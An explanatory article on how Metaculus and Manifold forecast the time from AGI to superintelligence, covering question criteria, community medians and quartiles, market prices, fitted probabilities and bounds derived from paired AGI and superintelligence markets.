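# Forecasting platforms on the time from AGI to superintelligence

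## What the platforms mean by AGI, superintelligence and the time between

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at essentially every task, though definitions vary between forecasting questions. Several websites collect public forecasts of when each will arrive. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, while Manifold users trade shares in outcomes with play money. Both sites also host questions about the time from a stated AGI milestone to a stated superintelligence milestone.

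The interval between AGI and superintelligence matters because it is the time available to react to AGI. If it lasts only a few months, governments and AI companies will have to rely on the safety methods, laws and agreements that were in place when AGI arrived. Ten years would let them study the first general systems in use, pass legislation, find its faults and amend it. A forecast of the AGI date is not enough to tell which situation to expect, since the interval could be short or long whether AGI arrives early or late.

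Researchers use the word takeoff for the course and speed of AI progress from roughly human level to far beyond it. The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems that can do it can help build their successors, and each generation may shorten the wait for the next. The argument for a slow takeoff is that progress also depends on things that more thinking does not speed up as much, such as chip factories, power supply and experiments that take weeks to run. An interval forecast estimates how long takeoff lasts between two markers but not how progress is spread over that time, so a forecast of three years could mean steady progress throughout or two years of little change followed by a jump.

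### Two bars for AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions on the arrival of AGI, and they set very different standards. The lower one matters most here, because it starts the clock in the platform's direct question on the interval, which casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, put to forecasters. The lower bar itself comes from another user: Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of what forecasters now call weak AGI. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, applied the plain name AGI to the same bar. Under that wording a single system must:

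- reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell machine from person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a former contest for chat programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam, the US college entrance test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
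- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system also has to be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This rules out a set of specialist programs under one name. Either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers resolves the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question resolves to the date the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later.

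Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relays a February 2026 claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that models had already passed three of the four tests: GPT-4.5 the conversation test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. Only the Atari game remained. The evidence is thin, since this is a news item about a social media post, and Blockchain News itself advises readers to check the claims against the original evaluations. The claimed passes also belong to three different models, whereas the question requires a single system to pass every test. But if Mollick is roughly right, the start of the forecast period may depend on whether anyone tests a general system on a video game from 1984. On a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on no because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

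The harder question, on the first "general AI system", dates from August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money mirror of it, reproduces the criteria. Here the yardstick is tasks that at least some humans can complete. One system must:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files, before judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
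- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, on its own, given suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read;
- average at least 90% across all tasks in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers many academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% on every task;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with a single answer to each.

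The text has changed since Manifold's users copied it. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the page as it stood in February 2026, has the 90% average but no minimum for each task. That makes the third item easier, but the general AI question is still much harder to meet than the weak AGI one. A person could attempt everything on the weak AGI list at a computer. The general AI list adds physical assembly and a two-hour adversarial conversation test. A system that could do all office work but could not build the Ferrari would not resolve the harder question.

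The dates reflect this. In the second half of 2026, the middle forecast on Metaculus' question list was 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, about 38 months later. The gap was wider in August 2025, when Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put the two dates more than five years apart. By late October it had grown to more than five and a half years, according to the figures that accompanied the questions by casens and Anthony.

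| Reading | Weak AGI: median (quartiles) | General AI: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 to 5 Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) |
| Late October 2025 | 27 Sep 2027 (9 Apr 2026 to May 2031) | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

These forecasts can differ by a year or more between two readings in the same year. Another reading of the list, from late July 2026, gave August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for general AI. Any calculation that starts from an AGI date should therefore state when the forecast was read.

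### How to read a community prediction

Metaculus explains in its guide that forecasters answer a date question by spreading probability over a range of dates, using either one bell curve or several, each with its own weight. The platform then combines these curves and displays the result as the community prediction. Metaculus describes this as a median of user forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

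In one form of its recency weighting, Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the latest 200 then carry roughly nine tenths of the total weight. The aggregate can therefore respond quickly to news, but the number of forecasters shown beside each question overstates how many people determine the current figure.

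The median is the date with half of the probability on either side of it, and the quartiles mark off the first and last quarters. In the newest general AI forecast, the lower quartile is 26 March 2028, the median is 8 November 2030 and the upper quartile is October 2036. The forecasters give an even chance that the true date lies outside the quartiles, so the range between them is not a margin of error that nearly always contains the answer. The upper quartile is about six years after the median and the lower one less than three years before it, because arrival can slip by decades but can't come much before the present.

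Both forecasts put some probability outside the range of the scale. According to Metaculus, in August 2025 the weak AGI forecast had 2.3% after 2200 and the general AI forecast had 1.4% after 2199. These shares cover both a very late arrival and no arrival at all, without separating the two. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform scores this part of a forecast like a yes/no question on whether the outcome falls past the end of the scale. The weak AGI forecast also had 0.1% before March 2020.

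Questions that ask for a number of months need a logarithmic scale, because plausible answers for the interval run from days to a century. On a linear scale of 1,200 months, every answer under a year would fall in the first hundredth. A logarithmic scale gives equal width to equal ratios, so the stretch from 1 month to 10 takes up as much room as the stretch from 10 to 100, and a forecaster can separate two months from six as easily as ten years from thirty. Such forecasts look lopsided in plain months. The newest quartiles on the direct question at Metaculus are 8.45 and 117 months, with a median of 28.1. They lie about 20 months below the median and 89 above it, but each differs from the median by a factor of three or four.

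How seriously to take the result depends partly on forecasters' incentives. Under Metaculus' scoring, forecasters expect the best score when they report exactly what they believe, but the reward for doing so is very small on questions like these. Metaculus averages a score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. The weak AGI question opened in 2020 and closes in 2200. If it resolved at the newest median, about 96% of that period would count as zero, however good the forecast. Forecasters must have other motives, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists several, including the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource.

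The same article reports that the community prediction is well calibrated, with events it puts at 70% happening roughly 70% of the time. The platform is about a decade old, so this record covers only questions that resolved within a decade, and none of those was about what follows AGI. The forecast date for AGI has slipped at least once. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market, records that the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. That day passed without the question resolving, and by the end of the month the median had moved to October 2027. One such miss does not show bad calibration, since half of the probability lay after the median.

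### What a market price adds

Manifold users buy shares with a play currency, while Metaculus users do not buy shares or stake money. A "yes" share on Manifold pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price works as a probability. The weak AGI market was at 29% at one point. Someone who believed the true chance was 40% would have expected to gain 0.11 units on each share bought at that price. Such purchases push the price up until nobody with funds left sees enough profit in moving it further.

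A market price gives more influence to people who stake more, while an aggregate of forecasts counts each forecaster equally, adjusted for recency. In *Metaculus and medians*, a critic complains that Metaculus users can't choose how much to stake, so someone who knows nothing about a topic counts as much as an expert. The reply in the same piece is that giving each user one vote and taking the median mostly keeps out the extreme answers that a determined bettor could otherwise force into an average. Play money also complicates the critic's case, because traders risk little outside the game by staking a lot, and a market on a distant event ties up funds they could use on one that resolves next month.

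The headline figure in Manifold's market on the general AI question is an expected value, 2036.38, or about May 2036. An expected value is a mean, and a small chance of arrival late in the century raises a mean but barely changes a median. Manifold's figure can therefore be years later than a Metaculus median even if the two groups agree on the most likely dates.

Markets also depend on whoever writes the rules, so a price reflects traders' beliefs about how the question will be resolved as well as their beliefs about AI. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 referred to the Metaculus question but was to be resolved by agreement among "industry experts". One would-be trader stayed out because they thought such experts were biased.

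### Asking about the interval

The simplest method, which casens chose, is to ask for the number of months between AGI and superintelligence. Each forecaster must then consider the two events together, including the possibility that whatever brings AGI early also brings superintelligence soon after it. The answer is a full distribution, with a median and quartiles. The drawback is that fewer people answer, with 357 forecasters on the newest list at Metaculus compared with about 1,800 for the weak AGI date.

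A yes/no market on a fast transition gives only one point on the probability distribution for the time from AGI to superintelligence. If traders put 30% on superintelligence within a year of AGI, the other 70% could be on two years, fifty years or never. Several markets with different cut-offs would give more points on the distribution, provided they all used the same definitions.

The remaining method compares forecasts from one question on the date of AGI and another on the date of superintelligence. Subtracting the mean AGI date from the mean superintelligence date gives the mean interval, but subtracting the medians does not generally give the median interval. For example, there might be three equally likely futures, in which AGI and superintelligence arrive in 2027 and 2037, 2030 and 2031, or 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 for AGI and 2037 for superintelligence, which are seven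 years apart, but the median interval is one year because the interval is one year in two of the three futures. Calculating the median interval requires knowing how the two dates are related, and forecasts from two separate questions, often with different forecasters and definitions, don't provide this information. Whether the separate dates are consistent with the direct forecasts is a different problem.

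Whichever method a platform uses, the definition of AGI it counts from can matter as much as the forecast. The two AGI medians are about three years apart, so "two years after AGI" could mean 2029 or 2032.

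## Direct forecasts of the months from weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus users can forecast the interval directly in two questions, both of which count from weak AGI. Matthew Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) has the narrower endpoint, a superintelligent oracle, which answers questions at a superhuman level but does not act in the world. It opened on 5 May 2020, closes in 2200 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300. The later question, by casens, ends with a superintelligent AI that can act as well as answer. It opened on 30 December 2021, closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

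Both scales begin at 0.033 months, or about one day. The oracle scale ends at 360 months (30 years) and the superintelligent AI scale at 600 months (50 years).

Metaculus's newest question list has no question on the interval from general AI to superintelligence. It includes questions about the world five years after AGI, on topics such as US employment and extreme poverty, but none of these concerns superintelligence. Two Manifold markets, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* and one that compares the dates of two user polls, use a six-month cut-off, so neither gives a full distribution. The direct forecasts therefore cover only the interval from weak AGI, the lower bar. For any given date of superintelligence, the interval from general AI would almost certainly be shorter, because general AI is much harder to reach than weak AGI.

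### What has to exist at the end

Under the rules of the superintelligent AI question, the AI must be able to perform any task that humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in the field. The examples include:

- ranking among the top players in professional e-sports and in physical sports;
- preparing and serving food;
- giving emotional and psychotherapeutic support;
- making scientific discoveries that could have won a Nobel Prize in 2021;
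- creating original art and entertainment;
- designing software and AI systems at a professional level.

The AI also qualifies if it can design sub-agents that do all of this for it. These may be specialists, such as a robot that beats professional footballers but can't operate on a brain. The weak AGI criteria, by contrast, exclude a collection of specialist programs.

Under a further rule, the AI counts as superintelligent if, for any given task, it already has the ability or can learn or invent it in less than seven days. During that time it may use the internet, along with computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. An AI that has never cooked could therefore still qualify if it could become as good as the best chefs within the week.

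It is unclear how the seven-day rule applies to robots. An AI might be able to design a football-playing robot in a week but not get it built in that time. If a design is enough, the date depends mainly on the AI's intellectual ability. If a working robot is required, the date also depends on motors, batteries and factory capacity, and the arguments for a slow takeoff are stronger.

The question resolves according to widespread media and historical consensus. The AI does not have to take a set of tests, so commentators could agree that it is superintelligent before any robot of its design has played a professional match. Weak AGI, which starts the interval, depends instead on an exact checklist.

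Weak AGI and superintelligence are also far apart. A typical college-educated person can pass the tests for weak AGI, while no human comes close to being the best in the world at everything. An AI that could do any office job would probably arrive somewhere between the two. The median of 28.1 months is therefore not a forecast of how long AI will take to go from the level of a skilled worker to far beyond it, which might take only part of that time.

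### What starts the clock

The measured interval depends on both how fast AI advances and when a developer shows a system that meets all the weak AGI criteria. Suppose superintelligent AI arrives in January 2031. If a developer shows such a system in January 2028, the interval is 36 months. If no developer tests a system on the Atari game until January 2030, the interval is 12 months, even though AI may have advanced at the same speed.

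This problem arises when a capable system exists but nobody has shown that it can pass one of the tests, or when its developers trained it in a way that breaks the rules. A late ruling does not cause it, because if a panel decides in 2030 that a system made public in 2028 qualified, the count of months starts in 2028.

The interval could be zero if no earlier system has qualified as weak AGI when the first superintelligent AI arrives. A superintelligent AI can by definition do what people could do in 2021, which includes passing the four tests for weak AGI. Read literally, however, the criteria might exclude even a superintelligent AI, because an AI trained on ten or more SAT exams would not count as weak AGI, however capable it was.

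The SAT rule already affects whether current systems qualify. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that all current language models have SAT mathematics questions somewhere in their training data, and added that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. A high score is only part of what the rule requires, so Ethan Mollick's claim that GPT-4 passed the SAT does not show that the model met the rule. The weak AGI question was still open in the second half of 2026.

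The evidence on the last test, the video game, is indirect. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, after about 112,000 steps over several months of play. In June another Anthropic model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is within the 100 hours that the weak AGI criteria allow for *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, the Pokémon games mostly wait for the player to choose a move, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. A model that needs several seconds to study each screen could therefore do well at Pokémon and badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Pokémon results make it more plausible that a general system could soon pass the video game test, but they don't satisfy its criteria.

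Secrecy could also delay the measured start of the interval, because a company might use a system internally for months before telling anyone. In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, uganda asked how much earlier historians will decide that AGI came online. In autumn 2024 the median of 60 forecasters was about 1,207 hours, or 50 days, with quartiles of 9 days and just over seven months. They gave a 16.8% probability to more than 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A hidden period of 50 days would hardly change an interval of 28 months, but a hidden period of seven months could reduce a true interval of a year to a measured one of five months, if the public learned of superintelligence as soon as it existed.

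In *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Vasco Grilo offered to bet $10,000, adjusted for inflation from January 2025, that the superintelligent AI question would not resolve unambiguously by the end of 2028. One commenter said they would not stake a large sum because the question refers back to weak AGI. If people could not agree on when weak AGI had arrived, the question might not resolve cleanly even if superintelligence existed. Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case, so the ambiguity favoured neither side. Forecasters would still have no definite number of months to predict.

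The same commenter also warned that a system that is clearly not a general intelligence might meet every criterion, which would start the interval too early. A forecaster who expects this should enter a longer interval than one who expects the criteria to delay the start, even if they agree on the speed of AI progress and the date of superintelligence.

### How the forecasts have moved

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Metaculus expected superintelligence 41 months after AGI, an early figure for the superintelligent AI question. *Superintelligence*, an index to his blog Astral Codex Ten, preserves the passage. Figures accompanying uganda's question put the median at 48 months in autumn 2024. The median on casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024 and 29.9 months by July 2025. It rose over the following winter, then fell to its lowest value in these readings.

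| Superintelligent AI question | Median, months | Quartiles, months | Forecasters | Below one day | Above 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | – | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 48 | – | – | – | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.15 to 120 | 320 | 1.2% | 12.1% |
| 28 October 2025 | 32.6 | – | 332 | – | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.46 to 135 | 332 | – | – |
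| By April 2026 | 34.5 | 9.4 to 124 | – | – | – |
| Second half of 2026 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 357 | – | – |

Small changes in the median deserve little attention. It was 32.3 months between August and October 2025, according to Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. It was 32.6 on 28 October and, according to the figures beside Anthony's weak AGI question, 32.8 two days later. Each median came from 332 forecasters, so a few revised answers may account for the whole change.

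The fall from 42.2 to 28.1 months is much larger, at about a third. The expected date of weak AGI hardly changed over the same readings. Its median was 2 October 2027 in the figures beside casens's question in November 2024, 27 September 2027 in late October 2025 and 3 September 2027 on the newest list. These dates do not support one possible explanation for the fall, that forecasters came to expect weak AGI later but superintelligence at the same time as before.

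This still doesn't prove that many people changed their minds. The number of forecasters grew by 74 between November 2024 and the newest reading. If recency weights rise with e^√n, the latest 74 of 357 forecasts would carry nearly nine tenths of the total weight. If the newcomers were the last to forecast, they could have produced the drop almost by themselves.

Barnett's oracle question began with a much lower median. It was 19.7 months in December 2024 and 19.1 in early 2025. By autumn 2025, when the question had 239 forecasters, the median had risen to 21.2 months, and on 28 October it was 22.4.

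| Oracle question | Median, months | Quartiles, months | Forecasters | Below one day | Above 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 20.8 | – | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | 19.7 | 4.47 to 119 | 231 | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| Early 2025 | 19.1 | 4.99 to 97.8 | 233 | 3.1% | 14.6% |
| Autumn 2025 | 21.2 | – | 239 | – | – |
| 28 October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.02 to 159 | 240 | – | – |
| By April 2026 | 28.8 | 5.9 to 173 | – | – | – |

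A lower median for the oracle makes sense, because a system that only answers questions needs no robots and no skill at sport. The two medians were more than 22 months apart in late 2024, about 10 months apart in October 2025, and less than 6 months apart by April 2026. This narrowing suggests, but does not establish, that forecasters came to expect a shorter wait between superhuman answers and superhuman performance at everything. The gap between the medians may not equal the median of the gaps individual forecasters expect, and the questions draw on different groups of people.

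Forecasts for the oracle are also more spread out. At the end of October 2025, the upper quartile was about 32 times the lower quartile for the oracle question and 14 times for the superintelligent AI question. The oracle question had the higher upper quartile, which is odd because an oracle is the easier endpoint. The oracle question is also weaker evidence because it has about 100 fewer forecasters.

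### From quartiles to probabilities

A curve fitted to a median and two quartiles can estimate the chance that the interval is under six months or under a year, which those three figures do not give directly. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the interval follows a bell curve, is the natural choice for a quantity that ranges from days to decades.

The reading with a median of 34.5 months has quartiles of 9.4 and 124 months. In a normal distribution each quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations from the median, so on a logarithmic scale the standard deviation is ln(124/34.5)/0.674 = 1.90 above the median and ln(34.5/9.4)/0.674 = 1.93 below it. These are almost equal, so a lognormal curve fits this reading well. One year is ln(34.5/12) = 1.06 below the median on that scale, or 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 29% probability of less than one year.

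The newest reading is more lopsided, with standard deviations of 1.78 below the median and 2.11 above it. Using a separate standard deviation on each side lets the curve match all three published figures. The percentages in the table come from this calculation and are not Metaculus figures.

| Time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Reading of 34.5 months | Reading of 28.1 months |
|---|---|---|
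| Under 6 months | 18% | 19% |
| Under 1 year | 29% | 32% |
| Under 2 years | 43% | 46% |
| Over 5 years | 39% | 36% |
| Over 10 years | 26% | 25% |

The forecasters thus consider a transition within a year slightly more likely than one that takes more than a decade, and both are realistic possibilities. A plan that assumes the median of two to three years would fit only a small part of the distribution. In the newest reading, the chance of an interval between one and five years is about 32%, the same as the chance of an interval under one year.

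The curve is less reliable at the extremes. In July 2025, casens's question had quartiles of 8.15 and 120 months. A lognormal curve fitted to those quartiles puts 7% of the probability above 600 months and about 0.02% below one day, while the forecasters put 12.1% and 1.2% in those ranges. The curve therefore probably also understates the chance of an interval under one month.

The July 2025 reading shows a very long tail even without a fitted curve. Its upper quartile was exactly ten years, so a quarter of the probability lay beyond that. Almost half of this quarter lay beyond fifty years, a category that includes the possibility that superintelligence never comes. Much of the probability beyond ten years therefore comes from a belief that progress will stall, or that the definition of superintelligence is so demanding that AI may not meet it for generations, rather than from an expectation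 of a somewhat slow takeoff.

The 19% probability of an interval under six months includes futures without a fast takeoff, in which AI advances steadily but the weak AGI criteria are met late because of an untested video game or a dispute about training data. The published forecasts do not show how much of the 19% these futures make up. If forecasters give them much weight, their probability of AI actually advancing from weak AGI to superintelligence in six months is lower than 19%.

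### Reasons for a short or a long interval

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question, which are short statements of what might change the forecast. The question by casens had none in July 2025, and Barnett's had none that autumn. Anthony's weak AGI question had some, but they are of little help. The two with the most votes in October 2025 were a war over Taiwan and an AI's admission to an arts university in Vienna. A more serious entry on power-grid delays and export controls on chips had no votes. The arguments behind the two ends of the distribution are easier to find in the wider debate.

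*My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Alexander's blog, bases the case for a short gap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The dispute is over how suddenly this would take effect. In a debate that *Superintelligence* reproduces from an earlier post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. If he is right, the acceleration would build up in stages, and much of it might happen before anyone declares AGI.

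Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts that the mediocre stage will come first but doubts that it will last. He compares AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes 0.999 further splits on average but grows without limit at 1.001. A tiny improvement in AI's ability to do AI research could make an enormous difference, and the mediocre stage might last a month instead of years. Alexander finds the comparison confusing. A chain reaction dies out because it loses neutrons, and he sees no equivalent loss in AI, so any system that can consistently improve itself would already be past the threshold.

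For the Metaculus questions, the length of the interval depends heavily on how much AI is already speeding up AI research when weak AGI arrives. The four tests measure conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and a video game, and none of them measures the ability to do AI research. A system could pass them all and be of little use to an AI laboratory, in which case most of the interval would pass before the acceleration began. Or AI could already be doing much of the research before anyone tests a system on the Atari game, which would make the interval short.

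*My AI Opinions* gives several reasons for a longer gap. Shortages of computing power, or basic limits to the current approach, might set in only after AGI. Training data could also make it easier for AI to improve within the human range than beyond it, presumably because the data are largely things humans have written or done. The post also describes AI skills as "spiky". An AI may beat experts in a particular contest because it is vastly superhuman in some respects, even though it is still foolish in others, while genius requires a large set of skills without such weaknesses.

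The argument from uneven skills is stronger under a definition that covers every human task, because the AI's weakest skill then determines the date. The seven-day rule reduces this effect, but only for weaknesses that an AI can correct in a week. An AI could surpass every living scientist and still not count as superintelligent because it could not produce a robot fit for professional sport. Society would then have to deal with superhuman research before the Metaculus interval ended, so even an accurate forecast of that interval could overstate the time available to prepare.

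## Markets on a fast takeoff and on separate AGI and superintelligence dates

Manifold's markets on the interval start it closer to the ordinary idea of AGI than the direct Metaculus questions do, but they give much less detail. Two of them concern a gap of six months or less. A larger group of markets covers the AGI and superintelligence dates separately, and combining their prices puts limits on the interval.

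### Bets on a six-month gap

Manifold's market on when a fast takeoff will occur has two conditions. First, someone must create a superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, or the first AGI must itself be superintelligent. Second, a superintelligence must cause significant and disruptive social, political or environmental change within the same six months. Examples of such change include fusion power, big advances in medicine, solutions to old problems in mathematics, and mass layoffs, and one is enough. Expert consensus decides what counts as AGI, but the rules do not define superintelligence.

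Under the second condition, a short interval between AGI and superintelligence does not always count as a fast takeoff. If a laboratory built a superintelligence four months after AGI but spent the next year only testing it, the market would not count this as a fast takeoff.

In March 2025, with 16 traders, Manifold showed a 42% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030. By February 2026 there were 20 traders and the price had fallen to 20%. The price combines the chance that AGI arrives before 2030 with the chance that takeoff is then fast. A price of 20% could reflect chances of 40% and 50%, or of 25% and 80%. The other option, "After 2030 / Never", doesn't separate the two either, since it covers a fast takeoff in 2035, a slow takeoff and no AGI at all.

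The polling market relies on a monthly poll that asks Manifold's users, instead of experts, whether weak AGI exists. "Weak" here means only that the system need not manipulate the physical world, which differs from Metaculus's use of the term. A matching poll on weak superintelligence was planned to start in September 2024. The polls do not define AGI or superintelligence. The market counts months from the first one in which more people answer yes than no on AGI. If seven or more months pass before the superintelligence poll also has a yes majority, the market resolves to no. Otherwise it resolves to yes, including when the superintelligence poll gets its majority first.

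When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. A majority that early would have started the six-month window with the chatbots of the day, and the market could have resolved to no before any takeoff began. If people instead argued over AGI for a long time, users might accept that it exists only when superintelligence was close. The two majorities could then fall within six months of each other even if AI had taken years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In 2025 Manifold's page for the market showed no price or resolution, so it provides a method but no estimate.

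One market comes closer to a conditional forecast, but with a different starting point. It is on whether superintelligence will arrive less than a year after continual learning, an AI's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of one user's markets, had it at 33% in June 2026, with 12 traders. A curve fitted to the newest Metaculus forecast gives a similar chance, 32%, of an interval under one year, but the agreement may be a coincidence, given the different starting points and the small number of traders.

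Other markets cover the trajectory of AI progress and can resolve without superintelligence. In January 2025 Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* stood at 59%, also with 12 traders. It can resolve to yes if AI passes AGI and enters a rapid cycle of self-improvement, even if superintelligence has not arrived. Seven traders gave "hyperexponential" progress a 24% chance in Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033*, which opened in March 2026.

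Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, bet real money. According to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, they gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. These contracts cover only AGI, so they don't measure the expected time from AGI to superintelligence. They also depend on an announcement, which OpenAI could make early for publicity or delay for legal reasons.

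### What two sets of dates imply

A Manifold user called RemNi created a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before each coming year, and a second series on artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and must learn quickly and from experience. A superintelligence must surpass humans in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Neither definition mentions robots or sport, so the endpoint is easier to reach than the one in the Metaculus question by casens. In both series, someone must create the system and announce it publicly before the deadline.

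Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* lists the prices of both series on 17 April 2025.

| Before the start of | AGI | Superintelligence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29% | 8% | 21 points |
| 2029 | 48% | 13% | 35 points |
| 2030 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 2031 | 63% | 33% | 30 points |
| 2032 | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
| 2034 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 2036 | 76% | 59% | 17 points |

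If superintelligence can't come before AGI, each difference is the probability that the world has AGI but not yet superintelligence on that date. At the start of 2030 it was 36%. Adding up these probabilities over time gives the expected length of the interval, which equals the difference between the two mean dates. Linear interpolation between the yearly prices gives about 2.25 years for the period from 2027 to 2036. The full mean must be higher, because the difference was still 17 points at the end of that period, but the superintelligence series doesn't include the prices for later decades needed to calculate it.

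The median dates were about five years apart, early 2029 for AGI and the start of 2034 for superintelligence. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* found the gap hard to believe, arguing that AGI would attract enormous investment and could automate AI research, so superintelligence should follow in about a year. Another trader replied that shortages of data, computing power or energy could slow progress, but agreed that five years was too long. The same prices could also come from traders who mostly expect a short interval.

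The prices do set a minimum on the chance of a long interval. Let A be the date of AGI and S the date of superintelligence, and choose any date t and any length of time k. Suppose that AGI arrives before t. Superintelligence then either arrives before t + k or does not, and if it does not, the interval is longer than k. The probability of AGI before t therefore can't exceed the sum of two other probabilities:

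P(A < t) ≤ P(S < t + k) + P(S − A > k)

Moving one term to the other side gives the bound:

P(S − A > k) ≥ P(A < t) − P(S < t + k)

The argument holds no matter how the two dates are related. A future in which AGI arrives but superintelligence never does counts as an interval longer than any k.

Subtracting the price of superintelligence before 2031 from the price of AGI before 2029 gives a minimum probability that the interval is more than two years. On 17 April 2025 the AGI price was 48% and the superintelligence price was 33%, so the minimum was 15%. Using February's AGI price of 57% would raise it to 24%, but that combines prices from different dates. Every choice of t gives a valid minimum, and the highest one is the most informative. On 17 April the highest was 19%, from AGI before 2030 at 60% and superintelligence before 2032 at 41%. A week earlier, according to the prices in Manifold's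 *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the same pair stood at 65% and 40%, which gives 25%.

Similar reasoning gives a minimum chance that the interval is short. If AGI arrives at t or later and superintelligence arrives before t + k, the interval is shorter than k. The chance of an interval shorter than k is therefore at least P(S < t + k) − P(A < t). On 17 April the chance of superintelligence before 2032 was 41% and the chance of AGI before 2027 was 11%, so the chance of an interval under five years was at least 30%.

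| Interval longer than | Minimum, 10 April 2025 | Minimum, 17 April 2025 | Maximum, 17 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 27% | 99% |
| 2 years | 25% | 19% | 94% |
| 3 years | 18% | 14% | 87% |
| 5 years | 5% | 6% | 70% |

The bounds are wide enough to allow anything from almost no chance to a 73% chance that superintelligence follows AGI within a year, as the sceptical trader expected. But they exclude near-certainty of a fast transition. Someone who accepted the April prices could not also be 90% sure that superintelligence would follow AGI within two years.

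AGI prices have since fallen a long way. AGI before 2029 was at 29% in April 2026, and in May Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15%, about half its level a year earlier. The superintelligence price has probably moved as well, so calculating a new minimum requires both prices from the same day. Subtracting the earlier 33% for superintelligence before 2031 from the 29% for AGI before 2029 would give a negative number, which sets no minimum.

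### How far to trust the prices

Some of these markets have too few traders for their prices to mean much. Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* showed 48% when it had a single trader. *AI Doom Markets*, a list of bets on AI catastrophe, warns that many of its markets are not liquid, so a small trade can move the price a lot.

The fast takeoff market has the same problem. The probabilities of its two options, "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never", should add up to 100%, but they added up to 118% in March 2025 and 104% in February 2026. In March 2025 anyone could have bet against both for 0.82 units and been certain to get one unit back, at least with a stake too small to move the prices. A fast takeoff before 2030 also can't be more likely than superintelligence before 2030. Yet the fast takeoff stood at 42% in March 2025, and superintelligence was no higher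 than 24% in the April lists. Different definitions of superintelligence might explain part of that gap, but a lack of traders willing to correct the price is a simpler explanation.

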